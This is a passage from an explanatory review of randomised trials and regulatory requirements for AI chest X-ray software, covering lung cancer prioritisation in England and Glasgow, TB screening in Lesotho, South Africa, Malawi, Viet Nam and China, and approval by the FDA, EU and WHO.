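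The 13 hours may be an overestimate. A typical X-ray waited about two days for its report, so X-rays taken on a Monday without alerts would often still have been in the queue when Tuesday's alerts arrived. Prioritising Tuesday's X-rays would have delayed Monday's. Some of the gap between the arms may therefore come from slower reporting of X-rays taken on days without prioritisation.

Within 14 days of the X-ray, 3.4% of patients on prioritised days had a CT scan (1,452 of 42,833), compared with 3.0% on other days (1,314 of 44,112). That is about four extra scans for every 1,000 patients, which could matter to a hospital, although the researchers did not test the difference. A simple calculation suggests that chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but randomising by day makes this less certain. The trial's main measures could not detect extra scans because they compared waiting times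 only among people who had one. The extra scans did not lead to more lung cancer diagnoses, which numbered 269 with prioritisation and 289 without.

### Immediate reporting by radiographers

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had given them good reason to expect a better result. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, studied 8,682 GP-requested X-rays at Homerton University Hospital in London in 2017 and 2018. The trial did not use AI. In randomly chosen half-day sessions, a radiographer trained in reporting wrote the report before the patient left. In the other sessions, radiographers reported within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without.

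Faster reporting can't explain a gain of a month, because half of the comparison group's reports were ready within an hour and 99% within a day. The difference was that patients in the immediate group were still in the department when the report was ready, and staff offered everyone with a suspicious X-ray a CT scan that day. Fifteen of the patients with lung cancer had a scan that day. In LungIMPACT, alerts came with no offer of a scan.

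The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The Homerton trial, radioX, included only 49 lung cancers at a single hospital. The researchers also changed their main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis, because the date of a diagnosis is easier to define. They point out that a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also took a median of 63 days, but that figure comes from only 11 cancers.

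LungIMPACT's figures suggest a smaller gain for hospitals now. If patients with a clearly abnormal X-ray wait eight days for a scan and 38 for a diagnosis, a same-day scan would save about a week, or more if it also sped up the later steps. It might, since patients who arrive at the clinic already scanned need fewer visits. But LungIMPACT's hospitals took 46 days even without prioritisation, 17 fewer than radioX's comparison group, so they had less time to save.

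Several hospitals have introduced AI together with a faster route to CT. SHTG (2024), Scotland's health technology assessment group, assessed one such change in Grampian and found that patients had CT scans sooner. The evidence on treatment and on finding treatable cancers was inconclusive, and the new service cost more. According to the LungIMPACT researchers, the Grampian evaluation covered 68 cancers, and mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 at an extra £3.59 per X-ray. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so the AI's own contribution is unknown.

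Randomised trials have therefore tested AI and a faster pathway only separately. A trial with four groups (neither change, each change alone, and both together) would show whether AI adds anything once same-day scans are available. It could well help, because a hospital that can't report every X-ray immediately might be able to do so for the flagged ones, if the software flags few enough.

### AI against no AI

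Radiologists saw the program's marks in both arms of LungIMPACT, so the trial can't show what effect the marks had. If the marks had helped radiologists notice 20 extra cancers in each arm, or if unmarked images had reassured them into missing 20 in each arm, the comparison between the arms would have come out the same.

The trial's *Health Economic Analysis Plan* (Clarke and Ndwandwe, 2025) distinguishes three groups: AI at the time of the X-ray, AI at the time of reporting, and no AI. The researchers randomised only the first two, since the participating hospitals already used AI when reporting. But most NHS hospitals have no such software, so the main economic question is whether AI at the time of the X-ray is worth its cost compared with no AI. Answering it will require modelling or data from outside the randomised comparison.

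Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge the limit, but argue that their result on time to CT makes them more confident that AI would not differ meaningfully from no AI. This does not follow, because any benefit from AI in detection should go to patients whose X-ray would otherwise have been reported as normal, and those patients had the same help on both kinds of day.

A Korean trial did compare AI with no AI, though for a different purpose. In *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023) randomised 3,576 patients who came to the emergency department of a large teaching hospital with acute respiratory symptoms. Trainee radiologists on duty read each patient's X-ray with or without the commercial AI program Lunit INSIGHT CXR. At least 30 days after the visit, researchers used the medical records to decide whether the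 patient had had an acute chest disease.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with acute chest disease whom the trainee identified | 317 of 472 (67.2%) | 324 of 491 (66.0%) |
| Patients without it whom the trainee wrongly flagged | 249 of 1,289 (19.3%) | 245 of 1,324 (18.5%) |

The program made no detectable difference to either figure. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity is wide enough that AI could have raised or lowered it by about eight percentage points. Hwang and colleagues used a version of the program that is now several years old, so a current one might do better. The reference standard was also demanding, because it counted some acute chest diseases that don't show on an X-ray, and help with reading the image can't reveal those.

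Another Korean trial, described by the medical news site Healio (2024), had a more favourable result. Seven doctors who were not radiologists read chest X-rays from 162 patients with AI and from 161 without it, and they found more lung lesions with AI. These doctors had more to gain from AI than trainee radiologists. The trial also judged their readings against those of three chest radiologists rather than the patients' eventual diagnoses, so a lesion counted whether or not it was clinically important. The two trials' results are compatible, and the doctors in the second are more like those who would use AI on the front line. Neither trial measured whether patients recovered faster or died less often.

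A randomised trial in Brazil should provide more evidence on AI compared with no AI. Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) have published its protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, but no results yet.

### When the software and the radiologist disagreed

LungIMPACT also produced one of the largest sets of reviewed disagreements between AI and radiologists. The AI's findings differed from the written report on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total. Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. The rest were not reviewed because of a limit on reviews of less serious findings, such as an enlarged heart.

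The program looked for 29 findings, and a mismatch on any one of them counted as a disagreement, whether or not it concerned cancer. If the program marked a nodule where the report described a mass, the X-ray could count as a disagreement even though both had found the tumour. This is why the 672 people whom the reviewers would have sent for a CT scan on suspicion of lung cancer included 232 who had it.

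The reviewers found nothing to act on in 21,511 X-rays, which is 76.1% of all the disagreements and 81.2% of those reviewed. The paper's summary gives 6,750 X-rays with an actionable finding, but this includes the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The reviewers recommended action on 4,994 X-rays, of which 3,077 were matters for the patient's GP.

Most disagreements were therefore false alarms or trivial, a complaint the Glasgow radiologists had also made about the same program. Reporting staff in LungIMPACT said they could dismiss most of the false alarms quickly. But 57 of the 21,511 patients whose X-ray showed nothing to act on were later diagnosed with lung cancer, so quick dismissal was not always safe. The lung cancer rate among these patients was about one in 380, less than half the rate in the trial as a whole.

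The more interesting group comes from sorting the 558 cancers by whether the report and the program had called the X-ray normal.

| Radiologist's report | AI result | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

In 53 patients, nearly one in ten of those with lung cancer, the software flagged something on an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, 68 days longer than patients whose X-ray was marked abnormal by both the software and the radiologist. If someone had acted on the flag, some of these cancers might have been found at an earlier stage. This is the trial's best evidence that the software could help patients, and the researchers want to study these cases urgently.

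The same 53 cases also count against the tool as hospitals used it. The radiologist could see the program's marks, which may have been correct, and still reported the X-ray as normal. False alarms probably explain part of this, since for every one of the 53 there were about 400 disagreements in which reviewers found nothing to act on. Making the software more sensitive would not reduce false alarms and could increase them.

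It is also unclear how many of the flags pointed at the cancer. "Abnormal" meant that the program had marked any of its 29 findings, so an enlarged heart would put a patient in this group even if the program had missed the tumour. The researchers say that, on review, they know of only a few definite errors by the person writing the report. To estimate how many of the 53 flags occurred by chance, they would need to know how often the program marks something on a normal-looking X-ray of someone without cancer. If it marks something on half of those X-rays, about 43 of the 86 cancers with a normal report would have a flag by chance.

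The missed flag also may not have caused the long wait. The 33 patients whose X-ray looked normal to both waited even longer. Small or hidden tumours are harder to see and take longer to diagnose for several reasons, including milder symptoms.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because the 450 cancers in the first row, which both found, include any that the radiologist noticed only because of the program's mark. The program's successes therefore can't be counted separately, whereas the third row shows the cancers it marked without persuading the radiologist. To tell these cases apart, hospitals could ask radiologists to record an opinion before seeing the program's marks, at least on a random sample of X-rays, and then send the cases in which only the AI found something suspicious to another reader.

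### The Glasgow trial

The RADICAL trial in Glasgow, where Steel and colleagues interviewed staff, used the same program but a stepped-wedge design. In this design, all sites start without the software and switch to it at different times, in random order. Researchers compare periods with and without the software, allowing for changes over time that affect every site. Glasgow's nine hospitals belong to three sectors, which switched two months apart.

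Three sectors allow only six possible orders, so a new scanner or a staff shortage in one sector could easily be mistaken for an effect of the software. The administrators also began calling patients directly when the software was introduced, so a shorter time to CT would not show that the AI was responsible, though the result would be useful to a health board planning to introduce both.

The Glasgow researchers have finished collecting data but have not published the results on reporting or scanning times. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports that they evaluated 87,000 X-rays and followed patients for 12 months, and lists four papers as still being written.

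Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026) studied the program's accuracy in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*. They took about 1,000 consecutive X-rays from each sector, and radiologists who did not see the AI results judged that 7.9% called for urgent suspicion of cancer. Two radiologists and the developer had chosen five findings, such as a mass or a nodule, that should trigger a flag, and the developer had set the thresholds. With these settings, the program flagged only 42.9% of the suspicious X-rays in a set held back for testing.

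The researchers then combined the program's scores into one score, weighted to fit local X-rays. The four most useful scores included the one for tuberculosis, probably because images the developer had labelled as TB look like those that Scottish radiologists find suspicious. On the same test X-rays, the new version caught 59.7% of the suspicious ones while flagging 12.5% of all X-rays, or 83.1% while flagging 23.8%.

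If the live service used the developer's thresholds, more than half of the suspicious X-rays would have stayed in the ordinary queue, limiting how much time the software could have saved in the trial. The proportion of cancers left in that queue may differ, because the radiologists judged each image without the patient's history or earlier X-rays. They would have called some old scars suspicious, and those X-rays would not have needed priority.

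Glasgow may still have more to gain from prioritisation than the English hospitals did. One radiologist there recalled finding suspicious X-rays that had waited a couple of weeks for a report. Moving such X-rays to the front of the queue would save far more than 13 hours.

### How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

*Radiograph Accelerated Detection and Identification of Cancer in the Lung (RADICAL)*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists the trial's main outcome as the time from the X-ray to its report, which it defines as the decision to recommend a CT scan or not. LungIMPACT would have succeeded on that measure, since AI cut reporting time by more than a quarter. Its researchers instead chose the time to CT and to diagnosis, and so concluded that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise these X-rays.

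Time to report is a suitable outcome measure for a trial of software meant to manage a backlog. It changes quickly, can be recorded for every patient, and requires only a few thousand X-rays. But almost any tool that reorders a queue will shorten it for the X-rays at the front. Such a trial can show that the software gets prioritised X-rays reported sooner, but its results should not be used to claim earlier diagnosis.

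Time to CT seems more relevant to patients, but it proved difficult to measure. About four in five of the scans in LungIMPACT took place more than 14 days after the X-ray, and the researchers checked these by hand and found that the X-ray was never the reason for the scan. Including them diluted any effect. If they are left out, a scan brought forward from day 20 to day 12 would enter the analysis as a slow one and lengthen the median. Measuring the share of all patients with a suspicious X-ray who have a scan within three days would avoid both problems, provided that the same independent readers decide which X-rays are suspicious in each arm.

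Time to diagnosis matters to patients, but it can be measured only in those who are diagnosed, so a missed cancer is left out until someone finds it. LungIMPACT's follow-up ended in June 2025, about five months after the last X-rays, while patients with cancer whose X-ray had looked normal to both readers typically waited nearly six months for a diagnosis. Some cancers from the last months of the trial are therefore missing. This affects both arms alike, but the same problem could bias a trial comparing AI with no AI. If AI helped to find difficult cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the trial, it would add slow cases to its own arm and could appear to delay diagnosis.

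Stage at diagnosis, meaning how far the cancer has spread, has a more direct bearing on survival. LungIMPACT found no difference in stage, but this is weak evidence of no effect. Nearly three quarters of lung cancers in England are diagnosed late, and with 558 cases the trial had a good chance of detecting a change only if the share found early rose from about 27% to about 38%. Diagnosing cancers a few days sooner would hardly ever produce so large a rise. Even if prioritisation had brought diagnosis forward by the ten days the researchers hoped for, stage would probably have looked the same in both arms, and a trial with stage as its main outcome would have made a working tool look useless.

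For a tool meant to catch cancers that radiologists overlook, stage is the better outcome to measure, since the possible gain is months. But the share of cancers found early can mislead. Suppose 100 people in each arm have lung cancer that doctors would find anyway, 27 of them early, and AI finds 20 extra small tumours that would never have caused harm. The share found early would be 39% with AI and 27% without it. The number of advanced cancers per 1,000 people X-rayed is a safer measure because the extra tumours would not change it.

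*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays identified 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers, about one per 2,400 X-rays. Those patients may have benefited a great deal, but the count alone doesn't show how many of the cancers would have been found within weeks anyway, how many were still curable, or how many people without cancer had a CT scan in the process.

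## Community screening trials of cases found and cost

TB screening teams visit people who have not asked for a test, nearly all of whom do not have TB. Trials of these campaigns usually measure how many cases each strategy finds and how much it costs. Deaths or infections prevented would matter more, but where one adult in 200 has TB, a trial would have to follow a huge number of people for years to measure either.

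Europe and the United States used chest X-rays for mass TB screening in the early twentieth century, but in 1974 WHO advised against it as poor value for money and unsustainable for countries with a lot of TB, according to *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam*. Interest in X-ray screening returned after a review of TB surveys found that X-rays picked up about 89% of people with TB, while questions about symptoms picked up only about 50%. Software can now replace the person who reads the X-ray, but a campaign still has to pay for the vehicle, the machine, other staff and the sputum tests.

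The usual summary figure combines the two counts:

cost per case found = cost per person screened ÷ share of people screened who are found to have TB

Taking X-rays in a village costs about the same whether or not anyone there is ill, so a campaign in a district with half as much TB will cost almost twice as much per case found. The cost per case in one district is therefore a poor guide to the cost in another, but it is a fair way to compare two strategies used on the same people.

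### TB TRIAGE+ and the paired design

The TB TRIAGE+ trial made that comparison. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone and in combination* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20,023 adults screened between September 2022 and September 2024 in 182 villages in Lesotho and three neighbourhoods in South Africa. The researchers wanted to know whether a cheap finger-prick test for C-reactive protein could replace some of the expensive sputum tests without missing cases.

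Everyone had a chest X-ray, which CAD4TB scored. Under the CAD-alone strategy, anyone above a threshold meant to catch about 90% of cases needed a molecular sputum test, Xpert Ultra. The combined strategy used two thresholds, the lower one meant to catch about 95% of cases. People below the lower threshold needed no further tests, and people above the higher one went straight to the sputum test. Those in between had a C-reactive protein blood test, and needed a sputum test only if the result was above 5 mg per litre.

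A conventional trial would have used one strategy in some villages and the other strategy elsewhere. Here, the team applied both sets of rules to each person and collected sputum if either set called for it. This is a paired screen-positive design. It can compare the two strategies without anyone knowing how many people in the villages had TB, because that unknown number cancels out:

relative sensitivity = (60 ÷ all cases) ÷ (69 ÷ all cases) = 60 ÷ 69 = 0.87

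Among 73 people with confirmed TB and complete data for both strategies, the combined strategy found 60 cases and CAD alone found 69. Adjusted for country, the ratio of cases found by the combined strategy to those found by CAD alone was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98).

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the combined strategy as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points. Both strategies found 56 of the 73 cases. CAD alone found 13 more and the combined strategy found four others, so the result depends on those 17 people:

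difference = (4 − 13) ÷ 73 = −12.3 points

standard error = √(4 + 13 − (4 − 13)² ÷ 73) ÷ 73 = 5.5 points

The confidence interval runs from −23.0 to −1.6. The combined strategy failed the test because the interval extends past −10, the largest loss the researchers would have accepted. The strategy was also worse than CAD alone, since the interval excludes zero, but the loss could still be smaller than 10 points.

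If the trial had instead screened a separate group of 20,000 people with each strategy and found the same 69 and 60 cases, the interval would have run from about 31 fewer cases to 13 more, too wide to tell which strategy was better. The study's statistician, Fiona Vanobberghen, makes the same point about efficiency in Swiss TPH's *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026). However, because each person goes through both strategies, the trial can't show whether one of them gets more people treated or saves more lives.

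The trial also did not include a group screened without CAD. It shows only that the X-ray screening did better without the blood test than with it, although Swiss TPH calls the screening "effective" in its headline.

### Why the blood test did not pay

| | CAD alone | CAD and blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests required | 0 | 7,058 |
| Sputum tests required | 4,491 | about 2,770 |
| Cases found, of 73 with complete data | 69 | 60 |
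| Total cost | $392,695 | $449,175 |
| Cost per person screened | $20 | $22 |
| Cost per case found | $5,454 | $7,486 |

The blood test reduced the number of sputum tests by about 1,700. But each sputum test avoided took about four blood tests, so the blood test would have saved money only if it cost less than a quarter as much as a sputum test, including staff time. Reither and colleagues attribute the lack of savings to the cost of the equipment and the staff to operate it.

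The blood test was also poor at selecting people for sputum testing. Subtracting the published totals suggests that it cleared about 2,600 people whom CAD alone would have referred, 13 of whom had TB, and referred about 900 whom CAD alone would have cleared, four of whom had TB. Both groups had roughly one case per 200 people, so a high blood result with a modest X-ray score indicated no more TB than a low blood result with a higher score. Raising the blood-test cut-off to 7 or 10 mg per litre did not change the conclusion.

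The 37% gap in cost per case is slightly too large. It is based on 72 cases for CAD alone, including three in people from Lesotho who had no blood test because they joined before the thresholds changed. Without those three, CAD alone cost $5,691 per case and the gap is about 32%.

Crowder and colleagues found that combining tests improved accuracy, but their patients had come to a clinic with a long cough, and the second test was used to catch people the first had cleared. In TB TRIAGE+, the blood test was used mainly to spare people a sputum test. In people who feel well, TB may be at too early a stage to raise C-reactive protein, which would explain some of the 13 lost cases.

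### Thresholds for two X-ray machines

The team had to reset its thresholds early in the trial because the scores depended heavily on the X-ray equipment, which was a full-sized machine on a trailer in South Africa and a portable one in Lesotho. It chose the new thresholds using older surveys that had used similar machines and had some sputum results. The South African threshold came from a 2019 survey in Lesotho that had used equipment like the trailer's, and the Lesotho threshold came from a study in rural South Africa that had used devices like the portable one.

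Changing a threshold during a study is usually a serious fault, but the researchers based these changes on outside data, so they could not have tuned them to the trial's own cases. The new thresholds may still have been wrong. Both were meant to catch about 90% of cases, yet 30.2% of people in Lesotho scored above the threshold used there, compared with 9.3% in South Africa.

The published costs per case imply that CAD alone found 41 cases in Lesotho and 31 in South Africa, or one case per 94 sputum tests in Lesotho and one per 21 in South Africa. The difference in the amount of TB found (0.31% of participants in Lesotho and 0.44% in South Africa) is much too small to explain this gap. The Lesotho participants were older, with a median age of 46 against 35, and 9.5% had worked as miners, against 1.3%. Older age and past mining work would both raise scores in people without TB. Alternatively,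 the Lesotho threshold may have been lower than necessary, or the South African one so high that it missed people with TB. Testing sputum from a sample of low scorers in each country would have shown which explanation was right.

Reither and colleagues conclude that a programme should borrow old X-ray data only if the machines are identical or the scores are similarly distributed, and that it must also consider who is being screened. Their experience suggests that using a similar machine is not enough.

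### People who were out, and people nobody tested

The team listed 32,083 adults in the households it visited and did not enrol 11,623 of them (36.2%), nearly all because they were not at home. No eligible adult who was present refused.

The absent adults had a median age of 35, and 53% were men, compared with 38% of those screened. The team therefore reached about 55% of the men and 70% of the women. Men usually have more TB, and the researchers think the men's absence is one reason the trial found less TB than national surveys had. Even if TB were equally common among the absent, a strategy that catches 80% of cases among the people it screens, but screens only 64% of adults, would find about half of all cases. A lower threshold would catch more cases among the people screened, but it would not find cases among those who were out. Evening or weekend visits might reach them, although the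 trial did not test this.

About 14,600 of the people who did take part never needed a sputum test under either strategy. Some of them will have had TB, and the trial can't say how many. The figure of 94.5% for CAD alone (69 of 73) is its share of the cases that at least one strategy found, which is not its sensitivity. The true sensitivity can only be lower, unless nobody in the untested group was ill:

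| If this share of the untested had TB | Cases both strategies missed | Sensitivity of CAD alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 94.5% |
| 0.1% | about 15 | about 79% |
| 0.3% | about 44 | about 59% |

The two assumed rates are those the Ugandan team used for its own untested participants in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, and neither comes from the villages in this trial. The comparison between the strategies still holds because the same people went untested under both, but the trial is not evidence that CAD catches 90% of cases in a community.

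### The modelled cost of testing everyone

After the trial, the researchers modelled giving every adult a sputum test without an X-ray. They estimated that this would cost $6,961 per case found, between the costs of the two strategies they had tried. The uncertainty ranges for this figure ($5,323 to $8,920) and for CAD alone ($4,294 to $6,777) overlap, so the ranking is not certain.

A ministry that tested everyone would be paying for the extra cases this would find. Including those cases raises the average cost per case from $5,454 to $6,961, so they must cost more than $6,961 each on average. If testing everyone found 90 cases instead of 72, for example, each of the 18 extra cases would cost about $13,000, close to the $14,000 implied by Scott and colleagues' South African model. The number of extra cases is an assumption, for the same reason that the sensitivity is unknown.

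All these costs come from a research project. They exclude the HIV, diabetes and blood pressure checks that the teams did on the same visits, and a national programme might pay more or less for staff, transport and supplies. The trial also did not estimate the cost of the cheapest alternative, which is asking a few questions about symptoms.

Of the 100 people with confirmed TB by day 56, 46 had no cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss. The other 54 were among the 1,545 participants who reported any of these symptoms. Giving sputum tests only to people with symptoms would therefore have found at least 54 cases with about a third of the sputum tests that CAD alone required, and without an X-ray machine. This approach would probably have had a lower cost per case than either strategy, so a programme choosing on that measure alone would probably prefer it, even though it would have left nearly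 half of the known cases untreated and possibly infectious.

### What happened after a positive test

The trial followed people for 56 days. By then, 70 (90%) of the 78 people whom the team identified as having TB at enrolment were on treatment, according to the patients or the TB registers. Of the other eight, four had been referred but not treated, one had refused referral, and three had no documented referral.

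Another 35 people had "trace" results, which the main analysis did not count as TB. A clinic retested 21 of them, and all 21 tested positive and were on treatment at day 56. Seven more were on treatment without a second test. These 21 are more than a fifth of the 100 confirmed cases, so a campaign that ignores trace results will undercount the cases it finds and lose patients who need follow-up.

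The teams also suspected TB in 102 people from their symptoms or X-ray, without a positive test. None of the 86 they reached at day 56 had started treatment. A study doctor had often withdrawn the suspicion without anyone recording it, so some of the 86 may not have had TB.

Some of the people on treatment may not have had TB. The team took a second sputum sample, for culture, from 48 of the 50 people without symptoms whose molecular test was positive or trace. Fifteen cultures grew TB and 31 did not. A culture can miss early disease when there are few bacteria in the sample, and the molecular test can also detect dead bacteria left over from an old infection. The trial can't show whether screening found TB very early in the people with negative cultures or put healthy people through months of drugs.

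False positives would also favour CAD alone, because that strategy sent about 1,700 more people for the molecular test. If one test in 500 were wrongly positive, those extra tests would account for three or four of the nine additional cases recorded with CAD alone. It would still have a cost advantage, but a smaller one.

### Malawi, 2021

An older trial in Malawi randomised patients, so it could measure what TB TRIAGE+ could not. In *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,462 adults at a primary clinic in Blantyre to one of three groups: usual care, an offer of HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a chest X-ray scored by an early version of CAD4TB. People whose X-rays scored 45 or more gave sputum. Because the participants were clinic patients with a cough, the trial concerns triage rather than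 community screening.

| | Usual care (473) | HIV testing (492) | HIV testing and CAD (497) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started TB treatment by day 56 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days to treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started on the same day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated TB at day 56 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra cost per person | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |
| Extra cost per QALY gained | – | $901 | $4,620 |

Patients in the CAD group started treatment at 2.86 times the rate in usual care, but the confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 7.87, and only 28 people in the whole trial started treatment. The researchers had expected 17% of patients to need TB treatment, but only about 2% did. At day 56, sputum tests of everyone who came back found two undiagnosed or untreated cases in the CAD group and two in usual care, far too few to show whether the software reduced missed TB.

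In the CAD group, 305 people (61%) scored high enough to be sent for a sputum test. MacPherson and colleagues acknowledge that usual care would have tested a similar share if clinic staff had followed the national guidelines. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the study team testing people reliably, which a clinic could attempt without buying software. As in Lesotho, people with low scores gave no sputum at the start, so the tool's accuracy can't be calculated from this trial.

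A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health. The researchers used $1,200 per QALY, three times Malawi's average income per person, as the most a health ministry might reasonably pay. HIV testing alone had an 84% chance of meeting that limit, but HIV testing with the X-ray added had no chance of meeting it.

Eight weeks is too short to judge the screening fairly, because the main benefit of treating TB early is avoiding deaths and lung damage months or years later. If patients in the CAD group had kept their gain in quality of life for a full year, each QALY would have cost about $660, well within the limit. But the group that had only HIV testing gained just as much, so the trial found no benefit from the X-ray that would justify the extra $16 per person. The trial is also old for this field, since it used version 5 of CAD4TB and TB TRIAGE+ used version 7.

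### Viet Nam

Unlike the trials so far, in which software replaced the radiologist, a trial in southern Viet Nam used software to reduce the number of X-rays the radiologist had to read. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of CAD-based Triage for CXR Interpretation During TB Screening*, the charity Freundeskreis für Internationale Tuberkulosehilfe planned 80 community screening events with about 300 people at each. At a random half of the events, a radiologist read every X-ray. At the other half, Lunit's INSIGHT CXR first classed X-rays scoring below 20 out of 100 as normal, and the radiologist read the rest. Anyone whose X-ray the radiologist called abnormal had a sputum test.

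An earlier run on stored X-rays had suggested that this would cut the radiologist's reading by 68.9%, from about 300 X-rays per event to 93. The share of people whose X-rays were called abnormal would fall from 17.8% to 12.4%, so fewer sputum tests would be needed, and the number of TB cases found would drop by only 0.2%.

The trial finished with 23,835 participants, but the registry lists no results. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Doctoral Thesis Defence* (2026), Andrew Codlin, one of the trial's listed contacts, was due in September 2026 to defend a thesis on AI-assisted TB screening in Viet Nam. The announcement gives no findings.

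The forthcoming results should provide strong evidence on workload but weak evidence on missed TB. Donor funding determined how many people the charity could screen, which was enough to detect the expected fall in X-rays called abnormal, but TB is much rarer. If screening finds TB in 0.5% of people, each arm will have about 60 cases, and a difference of up to 20 could easily arise by chance. The trial could therefore miss a loss of a third of all cases, and the stored X-rays will remain the main evidence that the loss is tiny. A fall in X-rays called abnormal is also ambiguous, because it can happen when the software spares healthy people a test or when it discards people with TB.

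A paired design, with every X-ray read both ways, would have measured the cases found more precisely. But randomising whole events shows how radiologists behave when the software has removed most of the normal images, which a paired design would miss. They might read the remaining 93 more carefully because there are fewer of them, or call more of them abnormal because the software did not clear them.

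### Yichang, China

A Chinese trial will measure how long patients wait for a diagnosis. It is enrolling in Yichang, in Hubei province, which has a high burden of TB, and plans to include 22,000 people with TB symptoms who have a chest X-ray at a township clinic, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection Chest X-Ray Screening for Improving Tuberculosis Diagnostic Yield*. The trial randomly assigns whole clinics rather than individual patients. In one group of clinics, a doctor reads the X-ray and records a judgement, then sees the result from a Chinese program called JF CXR-1 before making a final decision about further tests. In the comparison clinics, the doctor decides alone. The researchers will take the date of diagnosis from the national TB reporting system.

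*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports a test of the same program on stored X-rays from 93,319 patients in Yichang, 273 of whom had confirmed TB. The program flagged 229 of the 273, while the radiologists' original reports had flagged only 70. All 273 were eventually diagnosed, so the X-ray reports must often have delayed the diagnosis, and a program that prompts the doctor at the first visit could save that time in these clinics.

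The trial may include too few TB cases to prove it. If TB is as rare among its patients as it was in the stored data, the 22,000 participants will include only about 64 cases, split between the two groups, although TB should be more common among patients with symptoms. The researchers also plan to exclude people whose X-rays are of poor quality. In another study of the same program in Chinese township health centres, *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, 7.6% of X-rays never reached the software. Doctors will still see patients like these after the trial and will have to read their X-rays without help.

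## What regulators and guideline bodies require before use

Hospitals and TB programmes were already using chest X-ray software while researchers were still running trials of it. Three separate decisions lead to use, and none normally depends on a randomised trial.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main question | Evidence usually asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Medical device regulators | Is the tool safe, and does it perform as the company claims? | Accuracy, often on stored cases |
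| Recommendation to use | WHO, NICE and similar bodies | Is care with the tool at least as good as care without it? | Accuracy in the patients concerned, effects on decisions, cost |
| Switching it on | A hospital or TB programme | Does it work here, and can staff follow up the flags? | A local threshold study or silent evaluation |

### Permission to sell

In the United States, most imaging software reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the de novo route, which ResApp tried. For software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist, the FDA asks for tests showing that it improves radiologists' performance. Companies usually have radiologists read stored images with and without the software, which avoids enrolling new patients.

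The FDA normally wants a new application for any update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company can make the updates listed in a predetermined change control plan without applying again if the FDA has approved the plan, which must also describe how the company will test each change.

In the European Union, software that informs a diagnosis falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so an independent "notified body" must assess it. The company writes a clinical evaluation, which can draw on its own studies, published research or data from an equivalent device. The regulation normally requires a clinical investigation, a prospective study in people, only for implants and the highest-risk class. Once the software is on the market, the company must keep collecting clinical data and tell the notified body about substantial changes.

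The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including automatic record-keeping and human oversight. These duties cover medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, and were due to apply to those devices from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to medical devices.

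Great Britain accepts devices that carry the European CE mark, so a company can sell there using the evidence it prepared for the EU. Britain's own device rules, which date from 2002, don't require a prospective accuracy study for this kind of software either. Since June 2025, Britain has had stricter rules on the safety and performance data that companies must collect after sale.

Permission to sell is weak evidence that a tool helps patients. ResApp's children's app already had a European CE mark, granted under older and looser rules, when the FDA turned it down. All 14 products that NICE assessed for lung cancer in 2023 were class 2a or 2b medical devices, but the reviewers found no relevant study for ten of them.

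WHO also checks the safety and performance of individual products through a process called prequalification. Its draft requirements for TB software (WHO, 2024) cover only programs meant to replace a human reader. Under the draft, a prospective trial is "not essential", although WHO prefers prospective studies. The company would have to test the software on X-rays from at least two WHO regions not used in training, and compare it with at least three radiologists.

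The suggested study sizes are more than 3,100 people for triage, assuming that 10% have TB, and more than 15,350 for screening, assuming 2%. Either would include about 310 people with TB, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about three percentage points. The draft leaves it to health ministries to determine whether the software improves care. The draft also requires the company to list what has changed since each older version used in a study and justify why the results still apply.

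### WHO's recommendation for tuberculosis

WHO recommended CAD in 2021, conditionally and with low certainty of evidence. Its accuracy target for a triage test at the time, published in 2014, was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. But WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the recommendation relied mainly on a comparison with human readers.

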